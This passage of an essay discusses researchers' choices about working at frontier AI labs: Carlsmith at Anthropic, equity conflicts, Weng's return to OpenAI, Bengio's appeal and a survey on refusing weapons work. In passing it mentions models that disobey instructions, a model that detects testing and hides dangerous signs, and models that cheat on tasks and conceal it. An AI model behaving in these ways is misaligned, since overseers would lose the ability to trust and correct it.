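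He argued for joining anyway because he thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He said it can show the industry better practices, study dangerous behaviour in the newest models and press for regulation, and he felt worse when he imagined the field without it. He noted that this thought experiment must account for what Anthropic's staff would do instead, and that it may mislead because Anthropic employs so many of the people who work on AI safety. He also warned against relying on the company to do the right thing when that would badly hurt its business.

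Carlsmith thinks some people should work at Anthropic even if it does net harm. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, but a particular person's work can push the other way. His own job, writing instructions for models, is a debatable example, because better instructions will not remove the main danger if it comes from models that disobey them. He gave this objection some weight but considered the work worth trying.

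Readers asked him when Anthropic should drop out of the race. He had written that such a time might come, but not how to recognise it. One reader quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause was likely to achieve. That leaves a lot to judgement, and a model that can detect testing may not show the signs.

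Carlsmith was clearer about what would make him leave. He had agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there, and that he could publish anything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself. If he found he could not write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. But he thought he was more likely to leave because he had found something more useful to do.

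### Shares and good causes

The sharpest challenge to Carlsmith came from a reader who argued that anyone whose judgement might lead a company to hold back a model should not stand to lose a fortune by saying it should be held back. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and that it would be greatest in a decision such as whether to leave the race. He planned to take the shares for now and reconsider later. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own freedom, security and family.

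Another Anthropic employee said they had hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for something costly to the company. A reader objected that people are often unaware of what sways them. The employee accepted this, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were much stronger influences. If so, giving up shares would solve only a small part of the problem, and a worried employee would also need friends outside the company who disagree with her colleagues.

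The plan to donate removes less of the conflict than it seems to. According to a comment under Carlsmith's essay, relatively early employees can pledge up to half their shares to charity, and the company adds three dollars for each dollar pledged. For later employees, it matches pledges of up to a quarter of their shares one for one.

| For $1 million of shares | Early employee | Later employee |
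|---|---|---|
| Pledged to charity | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Added by the company | $1,500,000 | $250,000 |
| Charity receives | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Employee keeps | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Charity's loss if the shares halve in value | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |

The last row assumes that the company's contribution falls with the share price. Even if an early employee doesn't care about money for herself, her favourite causes would lose a million dollars if she persuaded the company to do something that halved its value. The more good she expects her donations to do, the more reason she has to protect the share price.

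But if only safety staff refused shares, they would earn much less than their colleagues in capabilities. Carlsmith worried that this would draw people who care about both safety and money towards capabilities work. He saw less of a problem if a lab paid its safety staff the same total in cash, which would keep the jobs attractive and remove most of the conflict.

Shares also affect whom an employee can convince. Outsiders, many of whom think talk of extinction is a sales technique, find a person without shares easier to believe. Inside the company, as another reader pointed out, an employee with shares can tell her colleagues that a delay will cost her as much as it costs them. Holding shares would therefore help Ruth persuade her managers but make it harder for her to persuade the public.

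Employers also judge people by whether money motivates them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a source who says Dario Amodei worries about recruits who come to Anthropic for the pay rather than the mission. Recruits who come for the mission are not necessarily safer, since they may find it harder to admit when the company has abandoned that mission.

### The price of candour

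Carlsmith published his doubts partly so that nobody would mistake his new job for an endorsement of everything Anthropic does. Some readers wanted him to act on them. One asked why views that many Anthropic employees seemed to share did not guide the company's lobbying, and urged staff to press its policy team. Another pointed out that employees of several labs had signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it was safe, and asked why he had not. Carlsmith said that he supported the right kind of ban and might still sign, but had not worked out how much public support to require.

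Holly Elmore had called him a sellout for joining. In her view, his essay made the decision worse, because he could not claim that he didn't understand the danger. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of extinction risk got a similarly divided response in 2026. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reported his words as an admission, while Cal Newport found them more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

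Both reactions are reasonable, because people want candour for different reasons. An honest employee gives the public information that the company might prefer to keep quiet, and she cannot fairly be accused of deceiving anyone. But on Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, an accomplice who knows that the main act is wrong bears more of the blame, so what she says can also count as evidence of complicity.

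That makes people who deny the danger oddly hard to criticize. Barnett and his co-founders think the risks are small, so nobody can quote them admitting that they are gambling with other people's lives. Lepora and Goodin would also ask what the founders should have known. The founders had spent years studying the arguments, so sincere disbelief excuses them only if they reached it carefully. But if peers blame only the people who speak openly, lab staff will learn to say less, and outsiders will lose some of their best evidence about what insiders believe.

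### Lilian Weng's return to OpenAI

Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI and later helped found Thinking Machines Lab, a rival. In July 2026 she left the start-up and wrote that its stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". The next day OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back. According to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, The Information reported that she would work on recursive self-improvement.

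The Next Web doubted that Weng's new job was the calmer one she had wanted, and found it ironic that a researcher who had run into her own limits would now work on machines meant to have none. But a narrow role in a large company can be much less tiring than running a start-up, even if its subject is alarming. Weng had asked for more predictable and clearly defined work, not less important work. She had also not said she was leaving for moral reasons, so her return did not contradict her explanation.

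Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) judged her by loyalty instead. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion only a year earlier, and Axios complained that founders of AI companies give up on their staff and investors more readily than earlier founders did. This standard has little to do with danger, since a founder who stayed for ten years and built a reckless system would meet it.

People who worry about AI care much more about what Weng will be working on. In Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", though he was speaking of the whole effort, not of Weng. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out that researchers have used existing models to write code for the next ones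 for years.

The later steps in automating AI research alarm people more than the earlier ones because they could speed up research more. Mint reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Real research would speed up less, because experiments need computing power and take time to run. But someone who automates the last tenth of the work may still do far more to accelerate AI than someone who automated the first quarter.

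Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thinks fear of this process has become too broad. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), he separates the ordinary use of AI to improve AI from handing control of its development to AI with little or no human oversight. He opposes handing over control and wants laws against it. On his view, Weng's job is acceptable if people still make the real decisions. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks development should go only as fast as confidence in safety allows. That condition is stricter than Ball's, because people could remain in charge and still go faster than that.

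A researcher with Weng's assignment might work on making the process faster or on making it easier for people to check and stop. Her peers cannot tell which from the project's name, and they would need to know before they could judge her by her role.

### Bengio's appeal

Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI with Geoffrey Hinton, wants people to move away from frontier companies. In an open letter on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless. He said he was not judging people who stayed, and accepted that they had information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and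 that their work sometimes conflicted with their employers' main goal of shipping the next model.

He repeated the appeal in November. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said that lab researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. He added that even the companies' safety researchers are contributing to the danger in some ways.

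Carlsmith and Bengio both think that the companies are not ready to build superintelligence safely and that governments should restrain them. Carlsmith concludes that a careful person can still do good inside a lab while the race continues. Bengio rejects the argument that a company must win because its rivals would behave worse, since every company makes the same argument. This is a strong objection to racing but a weaker one to Carlsmith's job, which Carlsmith defends even assuming that Anthropic does net harm.

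Bengio's letter also asked people to join the work of his non-profit, LawZero, which is developing AI that it intends to be safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. This gives him an interest in the outcome, but it is hardly a reason to doubt his sincerity, because he had changed his own research before asking anyone else to.

LawZero's research, like safety work at a lab, may also advance AI capabilities. LawZero hopes to train models that don't cheat on their tasks and then hide it. Customers would pay for such a model, so if LawZero publishes a method that works, frontier labs can use it to improve their products. Bengio could reply that the purpose is to get labs to train AI differently, and that LawZero has no shareholders pressing it to scale. Both are good replies, but a safety researcher at Anthropic could also make the first.

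People apply the demand for consistency unevenly. Bengio spent decades making AI more capable before deciding it was dangerous, and his admirers treat this change as a mark of honesty. When Sevilla, who began by investigating the danger, became less worried, some critics treated it as a betrayal. Both say evidence changed their minds. It is fair to ask either of them what the evidence was and whether he told the people who were relying on his earlier view.

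### What researchers say they would refuse

The disputes so far involve a few dozen outspoken people. A survey gives some idea of what a wider group of researchers thought, though about weapons and in autumn 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 17% of those they invited.

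The respondents judged military work mainly by what it was for. When asked about other researchers' work, 58% strongly opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 20% surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6% military logistics. Of those who opposed the weapons work, 75% said they would avoid doing it themselves, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation took it on. Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online.

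People can say in a survey that they would resign or threaten to resign without having to do either. When more than 3,000 Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven, about a dozen resigned, or roughly 0.4% of the signatories. That figure is not directly comparable with the survey's, because the survey counted threats as well as resignations, Maven was not itself an autonomous weapon, and Google gave way before more people had to decide. Still, even if a third of a lab's researchers say they object, the share who leave could be far smaller.

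We can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' survey how many people would quit capabilities work today. They ran it three years before ChatGPT appeared, and respondents were more likely to work at universities than people who didn't reply. 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, but a person can want that and still be happy to train larger models.

A weapons contract is also easier to avoid than capabilities work at a frontier lab. An engineer who objects to the contract can often move to another project and keep her job. Most of the opponents in the survey had this in mind. O'Callahan looked for such a move at Google in 2026 and could not find one.
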